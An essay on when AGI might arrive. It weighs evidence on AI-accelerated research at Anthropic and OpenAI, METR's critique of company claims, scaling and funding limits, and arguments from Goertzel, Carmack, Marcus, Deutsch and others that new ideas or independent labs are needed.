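None of Anthropic's research reached level 5, at which an AI system would find a problem, develop and test a solution, and put it into use by itself. People also choose the direction of research at OpenAI. When the company sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's classification of research tasks, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, high-level planning made up a minimal share. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents rather than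 how many researchers they could replace, since three agents running all day may achieve less than one person.

Some evidence does not depend on anyone's estimate. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding sessions. Each researcher also ran more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although they also had much more computing power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a public test called CORE-Bench, in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later.

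A company can speed up coding and still not speed up its research by much. At Anthropic, Claude now writes so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Engineers know this problem as Amdahl's law: a job can never take less time than the parts of it that nobody has sped up. If coding fills half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the researcher as a whole works

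1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.8 times as fast

If coding is half of the work, even instant coding would only double the pace. According to discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher writing in his own name, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code if the other half were a strict bottleneck. A larger increase in code could therefore mean that the bottleneck is looser, or that staff now write code to test ideas they would previously have skipped.

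### Doubts about the evidence

Companies have not always assessed themselves well. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claims about AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the staff survey for its sample size, the level of detail in its questions and their framing, and noted that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. Companies can therefore understate an acceleration as well as exaggerate it.

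According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the autumn polls in which Anthropic employees reported a twelvefold productivity gain very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into answering them and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster to the same degree. Anthropic also had a financial reason to look fast. It was preparing a public share offering that could be the largest ever, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor some of its measurements, Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*.

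Anthropic's published estimates fell short of a doubling in its pace. thezvi notes that the documentation for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the later Haiku 5.5 documentation gave about 1.7. METR arrived at 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Based on released models alone, one could still argue that Mythos brought a single jump and that the pace did not otherwise change. METR also cautioned that its index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If progress in those years was 20% below normal, a pace 1.9 times as fast would be only about 1.5 times the normal one.

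METR had seen no significant bottlenecks for the next twelve months, but Infobae reports that it lacked confidence in this finding and had changed its mind several times during the investigation. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended removing details of what drives the speed-up, partly because they could show others how to go faster. If he is right, Anthropic has an advantage in research methods as well as in money, and other laboratories could not easily copy those methods.

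Naam found that OpenAI's agents handled much shorter tasks for its staff than benchmarks would suggest, and the high rate of human intervention in OpenAI's own data fits his reading. Todd based what he considered the strongest case against rapid progress on a similar point. Training works best on problems whose answers developers can check quickly, whereas much professional work is ill-defined, depends on context and takes months to show results. In Todd's argument, AI could therefore become superb at tests but remain an assistant at work, and earn too little to justify training runs costing more than $10 billion. A lack of money would then slow progress sharply after about 2028.

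So far, sales have not followed that path. Customers have bought many agents even though they need supervision, and sales of these supervised agents alone may pay for several more generations of models. But these sales are not evidence that later agents will work without supervision.

### Why growth may slow around 2030

Todd doubted that companies could keep increasing their inputs at this rate much beyond 2030. In early 2025 they were already spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres that could handle $10 billion training runs in 2028. Another tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions, about the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. The one after that would cost trillions, which companies could raise only if AI was already earning trillions or had become a top military priority.

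Physical limits start to constrain scaling at about the same time. Todd estimated that AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 if sales held steady, so ten times as many chips would need 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many because most of its advanced capacity still went into mobile phones, but producing fifty times as many would be very difficult.

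Companies may also run short of researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025. Each discovery tends to make the next one harder, so companies need ever more researchers to keep up the same pace of progress. If the number of researchers has to double every one to three years, the supply of qualified people will eventually run out. Todd expected staff growth to start slowing in the early 2030s.

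He concluded that progress will slow unless AI is good enough by 2028–2032 to pay for its next round of training or to take over research. To illustrate the slowdown, he supposed that computing power and the efficiency of methods each grew by 50% a year instead of threefold. He wrote that a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would then take over 14 years instead of 2.5, but it would actually take about seven. Two threefold gains multiply to ninefold a year, or about 240-fold over 2.5 years, and two gains of 50% a year would reach that in about seven years. It would take roughly 14 years if one of the two stopped growing and the other grew by 50% a year.

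Even seven years would make a large difference to a forecast. Suppose AGI needs between one and ten further tenfold increases in computing power and efficiency combined, with each number equally likely. If the combined total grows ninefold a year, it completes about one tenfold increase annually, and the chance of AGI arriving in any given year is close to 10%. If each input grows by only 50% a year, a tenfold increase takes nearly three years, and the yearly chance falls to about 3.5%. Someone who thinks AGI requires a missing theory would reject the starting assumption, because no amount of growth in these inputs would guarantee that anyone finds the theory.

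The financial limit Todd described now looks less restrictive than the physical ones. Revenue has accelerated since he wrote, but a company with more money still has to wait for power stations and chip factories. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it sees no flattening in the trends so far. This is weak evidence, because electricity use can rise smoothly for years before a shortage stops the growth.

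Automated research could relieve the shortage of staff. Todd told 80,000 Hours that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at 60%. Todd thinks each leading company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers, though they would all have to share a limited supply of chips.

In 2025 Todd gave roughly even odds to AGI by about 2030 and to a marked slowdown, though he admitted that his figure varied between 30% and 80% from day to day. By 2026 he was describing three possibilities, including an intermediate one. An automated researcher might arrive within a couple of years and lead to AGI between 2028 and 2030. Slower growth in computing power might delay that researcher until the early 2030s. Or scaling might become too expensive first, leaving a plateau that could last several decades.

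### One laboratory or an ecosystem

In the *AI 2027* scenario, one laboratory pulls ahead, with few financial constraints and its executives making most of the decisions. Some critics of the scenario agree that companies will build AGI, but think they will need investors, cloud providers, chip makers, customers and governments to do it. A laboratory has to keep raising money, and whoever supplies the money or computing power can influence what it does. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, he depended on Microsoft's support to return. OpenAI has since tried to reduce its reliance on Microsoft by building its own data centres, but that has tied it to other partners, including SoftBank for capital and Oracle for servers.

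These critics expect the need to make money to slow research. A chip serving a customer cannot run an experiment at the same time. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, grew its revenue from $1 billion to $100 billion in six years because each new user cost it little, whereas every chatbot question uses computing power. Competitors less than a year behind would also hold prices down. Many customers cannot use a general model until another firm adapts it to the way they work, so an AI company's research budget may depend on how quickly thousands of other businesses change.

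Revenue growth in 2026 suggests that AI has been easier to sell than these critics expected. Their point about dependence has been more accurate, and Anthropic's planned share sale would add public shareholders to the people its executives must satisfy. If the critics are right, changing who owns or funds a single laboratory would have little effect on when AGI arrives, while a chip shortage or a loss of confidence among lenders would delay every laboratory at once.

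Others reply that ChatGPT came from a single well-funded start-up with good researchers. They expect the decisive advance to come from large groups of existing AI systems doing research together, rather than from larger models. That route might need fewer partners, but someone would still have to pay for the computing power to run the systems.

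## The view that independent funding would bring it sooner

Some researchers think the money now going into AI is paying for the wrong work. They believe AGI would arrive sooner if somebody paid a team to pursue it directly for years without asking for papers or products. These researchers share the same criticisms of universities and companies but propose different alternatives. Some want a few dozen people with a patient backer, and others want an international laboratory with thousands of staff.

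### What they think is wrong

Voss and Jovanović put much of the blame on incentives. Academics advance by publishing, even if their work never becomes part of a working system. Companies need impressive demonstrations, or a machine that beats people at some game, to raise their next round of funding. Most researchers try to improve scores on existing benchmarks, and few ask whether the benchmarks measure the right thing. Tens of thousands of people work in AI, but Voss and Jovanović think only a tiny number work directly on AGI.

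They count a project as AGI work if it completes an identifiable step in a detailed plan for reaching AGI. They say generative AI research, which includes work on language models, fails this test. But a project can pass only if somebody can write such a plan in advance. Researchers who expect to work out how to build AGI by experiment would fail no matter how much progress they made.

Voss and Jovanović think even a well-funded team with a good theory can fall into what they call the Narrow AI Trap, because people want to show as much progress as possible in the shortest time. The quickest way to raise a score is often for the programmers to solve the problem themselves and build their solution into the system.

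Suppose a team is building a program meant to learn any subject by reading. In six months, its backer will decide whether to continue funding it, based on a test about insurance contracts. The program now scores 30%. Six months of work on its general ability to learn would raise the score to 42%, while six months of writing rules about insurance clauses by hand would raise it to 90%. The team writes the rules, keeps its funding and finds an insurance company that wants more of them. The team never decided to give up on AGI, but when someone later gives the program a chemistry textbook, it does no better than it would have done at the start.

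Commercial needs also shaped Ben Goertzel's work on CogPrime, an AGI design he had been refining since about 1996. By 2010 he estimated that his company, Novamente, and the open-source project OpenCog had built perhaps 40% of it. Much of this was what Novamente's commercial projects could use, rather than what he thought would make the best foundation for AGI. He added that, as with a brain, having 40% of the system would not provide 40% of its abilities.

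The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has worked as an academic and founded a start-up that Uber bought, criticised both academic and corporate AI research in a 2017 *New York Times* article, which Asharq Al-Awsat republished. He gave the example of a machine that can really read, which would have to parse sentences, connect them with what it already knew and infer what the writer had left out. Marcus thought each of these problems was a lifetime's work for one university laboratory. Google and Facebook had enough people, but they had to report profits every quarter, so they concentrated on narrow problems such as placing advertisements, which he thought was unlikely to lead to major breakthroughs.

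The month before, researchers at Google had published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), Marcus named it as an example of innovation from Google. But he also thought it was the wrong foundation for general intelligence, because systems built on it learn which words go together without understanding the world the words describe. The transformer therefore counts against his 2017 argument only if language models lead to AGI.

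In *Gary Marx*, a blog reply that misnames Marcus, Picciano expected one or more of the large companies to make major breakthroughs within 10 to 15 years. He has been right so far, if language models count as a breakthrough.

### A small team with a patient backer

In a 2006 talk, Goertzel said that ten years would be enough to reach AGI if people really tried. In 2010, after finishing a 900-page book on CogPrime, he worked out what trying would cost. He wanted the smallest team that could make reasonably fast progress:

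| Role | People |
|---|---|
| AI programmers | 10 |
| Programmers to make the software run efficiently across many computers | 5 |
| Robotics staff | 5 |
| Virtual-world developers | 5 |
| Software testers | 2 |
| System administrator, project manager and head of documentation | 3 |
| Goertzel, his colleague Cassio Pennachin and a business manager | 3 |
| **Total** | **33** |

He allowed an average of $130,000 a year for each person, including overheads:

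33 × $130,000 ≈ $4.3 million a year

Computers and an office brought this to about $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. The same project might cost $13 million in Brazil or China, or $10 million if it hired more people locally.

The money would pay for what Goertzel called an AGI toddler, a system with roughly a small child's understanding that controls a robot or a character in a virtual world. It should respond sensibly to requests such as building something surprising out of blocks. He expected this to take about five years but allowed for three to eight. This system would not meet any of the usual definitions of AGI. Goertzel thought the remaining steps might not take much longer, but his budget did not cover them.

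The sum was tiny compared with what companies now spend. The money for one $10 billion training run would fund 400 such projects. At list prices, Goertzel's annual budget would cover the AI use of at most three of the heaviest users on OpenAI's research staff.

Goertzel knew several people who were interested and could afford to pay, but they wanted more confidence that the project would succeed. He complained that if they asked an AI expert at their local university, they would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away. He concluded that he needed a demonstration that would make people take AGI seriously, as Sputnik had done for space flight, but he could not easily build one without the money. Voss and Jovanović argue that the need for impressive demonstrations has diverted companies from AGI. A small team that has to keep raising money faces the same pressure.

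Goertzel hoped that a striking enough demonstration would also attract money for many other AGI projects. A hundred projects the size of his would cost $2.5 billion. How much they would help depends on whether the teams would fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a 2% chance of success. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Now suppose there is an 80% chance that AGI needs a discovery that none of the teams can make yet. If it doesn't need one, each team has a 10% chance of succeeding. A single team's chance is still 2% (0.20 × 0.10), but the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is only about 20%. Extra teams help much less if the whole field lacks the necessary knowledge than if researchers have overlooked something within reach.

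### Carmack's reasons for working outside the large companies

John Carmack, who programmed the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, thinks researchers have overlooked something within reach. He left Meta in December 2022 to work full time on his AGI company, Keen Technologies, which had raised $20 million. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he complained of groupthink among the leading laboratories. OpenAI, Google and Facebook had released image generators one after another, and he thought they could match each other so quickly because they all hired from the same pool of academic researchers.

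Carmack wanted his role to be like that of a random starting point in machine learning. A program that improves its answer in small steps can get stuck at one that is better than similar answers but far from the best, so researchers sometimes run it from several random starting points in case one leads somewhere better. He thought the rest of the industry was doing a great job in the direction it had chosen, but nobody knew whether that direction led to AGI.

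Carmack also worried about "off-ramps", the billion-dollar products that a company pursuing AGI will keep discovering and that will tempt it to stop looking further ahead. A former partner had invited him to start a company that would use AI to make game content, and Carmack thought it would almost certainly have become worth a billion dollars. He declined, and said openly that his own company had no near-term business opportunities.

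Carmack's experience at Meta gave him another reason to want a small organisation. Engadget's *John Carmack leaves Meta with a memo criticizing the company's efficiency* quotes his farewell memo, in which he wrote that "we constantly self-sabotage and squander effort". Video Games Chronicle's *John Carmack is leaving Meta* quotes another passage, where he says he had never been able to set a direction and have a team stick to it. cwejman's *John Carmack* includes Carmack's estimate that the organisation was half as effective as he would have liked. But Carmack was complaining about Meta's virtual reality work, so the memo is better evidence that large companies waste effort than that they neglect AGI.

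Carmack put his own chance of success at perhaps a couple of per cent and told Dallas Innovates that the bet probably would not pay off. He still thought it worthwhile because AGI would be worth trillions of dollars. A 2% chance of $1 trillion is worth $20 billion on average, a thousand times what his investors had put in. But a 2% chance of success would hardly change a forecast of when AGI will arrive. If success brought AGI forward by ten years, the expected date would move by 0.2 years, or about ten weeks.

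In 2023 Richard Sutton began working with Carmack, according to Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development*. Sutton is the principal founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes a robot Carmack was working on by 2025, which plays a real Atari console using a camera and a mechanical joystick. He thought that AI researchers had become too comfortable with simulations that wait for the program to make its move. Such a robot has no obvious customer, so he seems to have avoided being diverted into commercial work.

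### Whether a small team could be enough

Carmack expects the program for AGI to be a few tens of thousands of lines long, short enough for one person to write. He argues that the instructions for building an intelligent system need not be very long, because human DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information and, by his estimate, only about 40 megabytes of that describes the brain.

A short program can still take a long time to find. Carmack notes that the core of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is also only thousands of lines of code. OpenAI later employed thousands of people, because learning which short program to write takes many experiments. Carmack thought that roughly half a dozen important insights were still missing, but one person working alone may never find any of them.

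He also said little about the cost of hardware. He described the AI of the time as a simple program run on a massive scale, and expected AGI to be the same. By his rough estimate, the brain could have about 500 times as many connections as the largest models then had adjustable values, though he thought the comparison overstated the computing power AGI would need. He expected sufficient hardware to be commonly available within a decade.

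Goertzel had to assume that very little hardware would be enough. In 2010 OpenCog's best computer had 16 processors and 96 gigabytes of memory. He guessed that a toddler would need hundreds of ordinary four-processor machines, and he was 99% sure that a couple of hundred would be enough for the research. Voss and Jovanović think that ChatGPT's success suggests hardware may no longer be a major bottleneck. But ChatGPT needed a great deal of computing power, so its success suggests at most that this much is enough. A small laboratory could manage with much less only if its design learned far more efficiently, as Voss and Jovanović expect theirs to.

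Goertzel's staffing plan also assumed that the design was essentially right. He acknowledged that several problems, each worth a doctoral thesis, were still unsolved, but he thought every part was very likely to work roughly as he expected. Even so, the whole system could be unlikely to work. If five such problems each had an independent 80% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving them all would be about 33% (0.8⁵). He had already had a larger team from 1998 to 2001, when 45 people at his company Webmind worked on AGI, and he said this had taught him partly what not to do.

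### An international laboratory like CERN

Marcus thinks a team of a few dozen would be far too small. In 2017 he proposed an international effort modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which has thousands of scientists and billions of dollars and shares its results with the world. He called OpenAI, which had about 50 staff at the time, tiny by comparison.

Four years later, he told the Carnegie Council that the project would need one shared mission and suggested teaching machines to understand medical research. The system would have to read a paper, work out whether the experiment had a control group and combine its findings with those of other studies. Marcus thought this was too big for a start-up or a university laboratory, and that Google might contribute, but perhaps not enough. He also admired CERN's culture because its physicists put the common goal ahead of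 their own reputations more than most scientists do.

The project would also need a huge store of knowledge about the world, which Marcus says nobody wants to build alone. Economists would call this a public-good problem. Suppose the store costs $1 billion and would be worth $300 million to each of ten companies. It would be worth $3 billion to them together, but any company that built it alone and shared it would lose $700 million. A public laboratory could build it for everyone. The argument is weaker if one company can earn back the whole cost by keeping the result to itself, as AI companies now try to do with their models.

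CERN's example may not carry over to AGI. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider with a theory that predicted the Higgs boson and let them work out roughly what sort of machine could find it, and nobody has a comparable theory of AGI. Marcus's medical mission would give the laboratory a clear target, but the laboratory might then fall into the Narrow AI Trap by building a system that is excellent at reading medical papers and useless for anything else. Companies have meanwhile made progress on similar problems without a CERN. Their models can now reproduce the results of many published computing papers when given the code and data.

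Another difficulty is that a public laboratory with CERN's resources could not compete with the companies at scaling, so it would need a better method or a much larger budget. A budget of a few billion dollars was huge compared with OpenAI's in 2017, but Todd estimates that the chips for a $10 billion training run would now cost about $100 billion. Picciano also doubted that large companies would give up their own interest in AI or work together. If that is right, they are less likely to lend the laboratory their computers or staff.

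The idea has remained popular, but many of its supporters now want it for other reasons. GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, traces it to a speech Marcus gave there in 2017 and says that a European Union investment programme and a Swiss-led computing network have drawn on the analogy. CFG, a European think tank, proposes a laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would study how models work and how to make them reliable, and would also scale up promising approaches. The laboratory would do part of the work itself. Programme directors with wide freedom to choose projects would fund the rest, as at the US defence research agency DARPA.

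CFG recommends that a European version have one centre for researchers, one to five for computing, and private co-funding from companies that pass screening. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, by Reddel and Pataki, cites former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's warning that Europe could become totally dependent on AI models made elsewhere. A laboratory could reduce that dependence, or make AI safer, without bringing AGI sooner.

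Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also spoken of an international equivalent of CERN. He wants a rigorous scientific approach to the final steps towards AGI, and a laboratory built to take that approach might postpone AGI. He has said that pausing development would need worldwide agreement, and he admits that international cooperation is "a little bit tricky at the moment".

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China does. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb after physicists had discovered nuclear fission, so its leaders knew what physical process they were trying to use. The commission also proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. That would give the companies more money but leave much of the research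 to them, so it would not address Marcus's complaint about them.

### Why the claim is hard to test

The claim that "AGI will come within ten years if we really try" is almost impossible to refute. Ten years after Goertzel's talk there was no AGI, but nobody had tried in the way he meant. Voss and Jovanović similarly suggest that AGI does not exist because no project has had both the right theory and enough money. They can blame the theory if a well-funded project fails, or a lack of money if a project with their preferred theory fails.

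A backer can limit these excuses by agreeing in advance what counts as enough. Suppose the backer gives a design a 20% chance of being right, and a right design would produce a toddler within five years 90% of the time. If the team spends its full budget and fails, the chance that the design is right falls to:

(0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80) ≈ 2.4%

Now suppose that nobody agreed on a budget, and the backer thinks there is a 50% chance that the money was too little for any design to succeed. A right design would then succeed only 45% of the time, and after a failure its chance of being right would be:

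(0.20 × 0.55) ÷ (0.20 × 0.55 + 0.80) ≈ 12%

The vaguer the condition, the less anyone learns from the money.

Voss and Jovanović say that an early AGI system will necessarily do very badly on existing benchmarks, which makes outside checks even harder. They could be right, but a failed system would also do badly. Goertzel's promise was easier to check, because he predicted that three to five years of proper funding would bring dramatic progress visible to outsiders. But he was less firm about the date. When a reader questioned his five-year estimate, he answered that the difference between two, five and fifteen years was not critical.

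Most of these advocates would benefit if people believed them. Voss runs an AI company, AIGO.ai, and the paper he wrote with Jovanović recommends their own architecture. Goertzel was asking for money for his own project, and Marcus's laboratory would pursue the kind of AI he has promoted for years. The leaders of large AI companies have at least as much to gain from the opposite view, so self-interest is a reason to check both sides' claims rather than dismiss either.

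Goertzel's remark that almost everyone with a passion for AGI seems to have their own approach is more damaging. If ten people each give their own design an 80% chance of being the only one that works, they can't all be well calibrated, because the chances can't total more than 100%. A backer who knew nothing else about the designs should give each at most a 10% chance.

Goertzel accepted that he might be deluding himself but thought this unlikely after so many years of examining the design and discussing it with other experts. He believed in the design enough to work 80-hour weeks, spending half the time on AGI and the other half earning his living from software. A former OpenCog volunteer told him that the project needed a fixed engineering plan more than it needed money, and that paying programmers wouldn't guarantee success. Goertzel replied that the design was stable enough to guide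 the work and that progress had slowed since 2008 because funding had fallen. Even if he was right about the slowdown, it is only evidence that money helped his team write software faster, and it doesn't settle whether the software was leading to AGI.

In December 2025, Marcus called large language models "a dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. He said they let people think about what a world with AGI would be like, but lack a model of how the world works and cannot reliably follow instructions such as "don't hallucinate". Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* reports that in 2026 he argued AGI would require combining neural networks with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and facts. He also said that large companies had quietly begun to combine the two, for instance in Anthropic's programming tool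 Claude Code, while claiming in public that scaling would be enough.

If Marcus is right about the companies, the case for a separate laboratory is weaker than it was in 2017, because the companies, which have most of the money, are already doing the research he wanted it to do. In April 2026 he wrote that society could spend another trillion dollars on language models or on new hybrid approaches, and that he knew which he would choose. Companies could choose to fund hybrid approaches as easily as governments could.

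## The view that a new discipline has to come first

Some people think neither the large companies nor a well-funded independent team can build AGI yet, because nobody knows what to build. They expect the answer to come from philosophy, cognitive science or a branch of AI research that is still small. David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded quantum computing, makes the most radical case. Others agree that something is missing but describe it in more practical terms, and one of them designed tests to show when somebody has found it.

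### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch set out his argument in an essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He starts from the universality of computation, a result in physics. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can be programmed to simulate the behavior of any physical object as closely as desired. The brain is a physical object, so some program can do what a brain does, and AGI must be possible.

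The blog response *Why no AGI?* (Conscious Entities, 2015) reaches the same conclusion more directly, saying it seems natural that a machine could do whatever a brain can. Universality supports a stronger claim. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that brains and other computers differ only in speed and memory, so love or mathematical insight needs no special kind of matter. A device that computed the right signals and chemical adjustments could replace the part of the brain that produces them. These arguments don't show how much time and memory a machine would need. If the only program anyone could write were a simulation of the brain's chemistry, it might need more than anyone will ever have.

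Deutsch thinks the program would have to create new explanations, an ability that he believes only people have and that makes them people. Gorillas can learn useful behaviour from one another without understanding what it is for. Patel raised the case of a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps at a door handle, although it has never seen anyone open the door that way, which looks like a guess followed by a test. Deutsch replied that animals' genes contain sophisticated programs for coping with new surroundings, and that another animal with the same program would do the same thing in the same circumstances. He added that the cat could not tell a story about what it had done.

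Patel suspected that the cat had a limited form of creativity. If he is right, researchers might build creativity up by degrees, and today's systems could be partway there. Deutsch thinks creativity is different in kind. He wrote in 2012 that the field had made "no progress whatever" towards AGI in six decades. The summary of Deutsch and Siskin's talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* includes the claim that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

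Deutsch next argues that nobody knows how people create explanations, and that ordinary software development won't reveal it. Programmers usually work from a specification. A temperature converter must turn 100 °C into 212 °F, and a tester can check that it does. Suppose a customer instead orders a program that will produce a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. If the customer specifies the acceptable answers in advance, none of them will be new. A reader in the online discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* objected that a program could generate hypotheses at random and reject those that conflict with the data. Nobody would need to know the answer in advance, but random guessing would take far too long, so someone would still have to work out how to generate good guesses.

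Deutsch concludes that developing AGI is "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology", because developers need a theory of how minds create knowledge before they can decide what their program should do. He argues that humans have this ability and apes don't, so the information behind it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A single idea might therefore be enough, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

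Another participant in the discussion found a gap in the DNA argument. Suppose intelligence has four components and chimpanzees already have three. The fourth might take very little DNA to encode, but a developer who starts with an empty computer would have to build all four.

### Conjecture and criticism

Deutsch takes his theory of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper, who denied that people derive theories from observations. In Popper's account, people guess at an explanation (conjecture), look for mistakes in it (criticism), and keep it only until they find a better one. Deutsch's example is the calendar. He had seen thousands of dates beginning with 19 and no exceptions, but the change to 20 didn't surprise him because he knew how people number years and didn't need to extrapolate from past dates.

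Several readers thought this example unfair to statistical methods. A program trained only on those dates would get the next one wrong, but one that had also learned arithmetic would not. Language models are trained on a lot of text about arithmetic and calendars, so the example no longer distinguishes people from machines.

Deutsch has a better argument against the idea that thinking consists of updating probabilities. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), he points out that updating can adjust existing guesses or choose among them, but cannot produce a new one. Suppose a mechanic thinks a car won't start because of a flat battery (50%), an empty tank (30%) or a broken starter motor (20%). She finds that the battery is fine, so the probabilities of the other two rise to 60% and 40%. If the real cause is a cable that a mouse chewed through, updating won't add it to her list.

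One mathematical scheme, Solomonoff induction, avoids this problem by starting with every possible hypothesis. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program, gives shorter programs a higher probability, and discards those that conflict with the data. But there are too many programs to check. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, programs that are 100 bits long, roughly the length of a dozen characters of text. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years. So any practical thinker has to come up with promising hypotheses early.

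One of Deutsch's critics in the discussion considers AGI an engineering problem, because creativity is "just search" guided by experience of similar problems. Another participant answered that this was like saying dark matter is just physics, which is true but doesn't help solve the problem. Language models have since strengthened the engineering view, because a model trained on much of what people have written makes far better guesses than a random program would, and a second program can check them.

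Deutsch would probably say such a system still lacks something, because somebody else has decided what counts as success. He compares it to a chess program. Programmers have improved chess programs since 1948 by increasingly limiting their search to moves likely to lead to checkmate. A general intelligence could decide mid-game to aim for the most interesting position, or invent a different game. On his account, people's goals are also guesses, which they revise as they go.

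Popper also argued that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow, because predicting an idea in detail would mean already having it. This is why Deutsch can call AGI inevitable without giving a date. He sees no sign that it is imminent, but he cannot tell whether the idea it requires will take five years or 500.

A forecaster can still attach a number to this ignorance. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every possible yearly chance of success as equally plausible. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success within the next *m* years is *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). Researchers held the workshop that McCarthy had proposed in 1956, so seventy years of failure gives a chance for the next ten of:

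10 ÷ (70 + 10 + 1) ≈ 12%

Deutsch would reject this calculation because it extrapolates from the past. The calculation also does not account for how many more people work on AI now than in 1956.

If he is right about the obstacle, the companies' spending hardly affects when AGI arrives. Philosophers need little funding beyond a salary, but a donor who wanted to bring AGI forward would not know whom to fund.

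### What researchers think is missing

Scientists who think current methods are incomplete usually name a particular missing ability. Voss and Jovanović want a cognitive architecture, a design that contains all the structures a mind needs and specifies how they work together. They complain that a language model acquires almost all its knowledge before release and does not learn during use. Further training can also make a neural network worse at what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Their system would learn continuously, form its own concepts, and monitor its own reasoning. A screen, keyboard and mouse would be enough for it, so it would not need human senses or dexterity.

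Voss and Jovanović would take the design from cognitive science, which they say the field neglects because most leading AI researchers trained in statistics, mathematics or formal logic. But researchers have worked on cognitive architectures for decades, and they admit that none has shown enough commercial promise to win wide use or much funding. They attribute this to inefficient designs and the lack of a deep theory of learning.

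Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start a company based on his ideas, thinks AI needs a world model, which predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that makes these predictions in abstract terms. When a glass slides off a table, the system should predict that the glass will break, but not where every shard will land. It could then test several actions in its model and carry out the best one. Engineers already use this kind of planning to control machinery. LeCun also draws on the way infants learn about objects by watching them.

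LeCun has argued that language models are bound to fail at long tasks because their errors accumulate. If a model has an independent 1% chance of going wrong at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 500 steps it is under 1%. But this holds only if the model never corrects a mistake. If it corrects nine out of ten, the chance for 500 steps rises to about 61%. METR has found that models can complete steadily longer tasks, which suggests that they have become much better at avoiding or correcting errors.

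Richard Sutton, Carmack's collaborator, wants a system that learns from experience by acting, observing the results and adjusting itself for as long as it runs. A language model learns mainly from what people have written, and companies usually stop training it before customers use it. Sutton's discipline, reinforcement learning, already exists, but the companies mostly use it to prepare a model for release. One obstacle is that networks can lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Sutton and his colleagues found that networks trained with standard methods on long sequences of tasks eventually learned no better than a much simpler network. They prevented this by continually resetting a small number of little-used units. A problem that can be fixed by changing the training method hardly calls for a new discipline, though nobody has shown that this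 fix works for the largest models.

François Chollet, who has accused OpenAI of delaying AGI, argues that researchers have been measuring skill instead of intelligence. A developer can give a system almost any skill by supplying enough practice material. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. Chollet expects progress from combining neural networks with program synthesis, in which a computer writes a short program to fit a few examples. The network would suggest which programs to try, to keep the search from taking too long.

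Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, one of the largest AI laboratories, draws on neuroscience. *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a 2007 study in which he examined patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. He found that memory and imagination seemed to share a mechanism, which rebuilds the past when we remember and recombines pieces of it when we imagine. Hassabis now describes imagination as a type of simulation, and thinks AI may have to learn from images and sound before it can form new concepts. He still said in 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away, so someone can believe that an important idea is missing and expect a company to find it soon.

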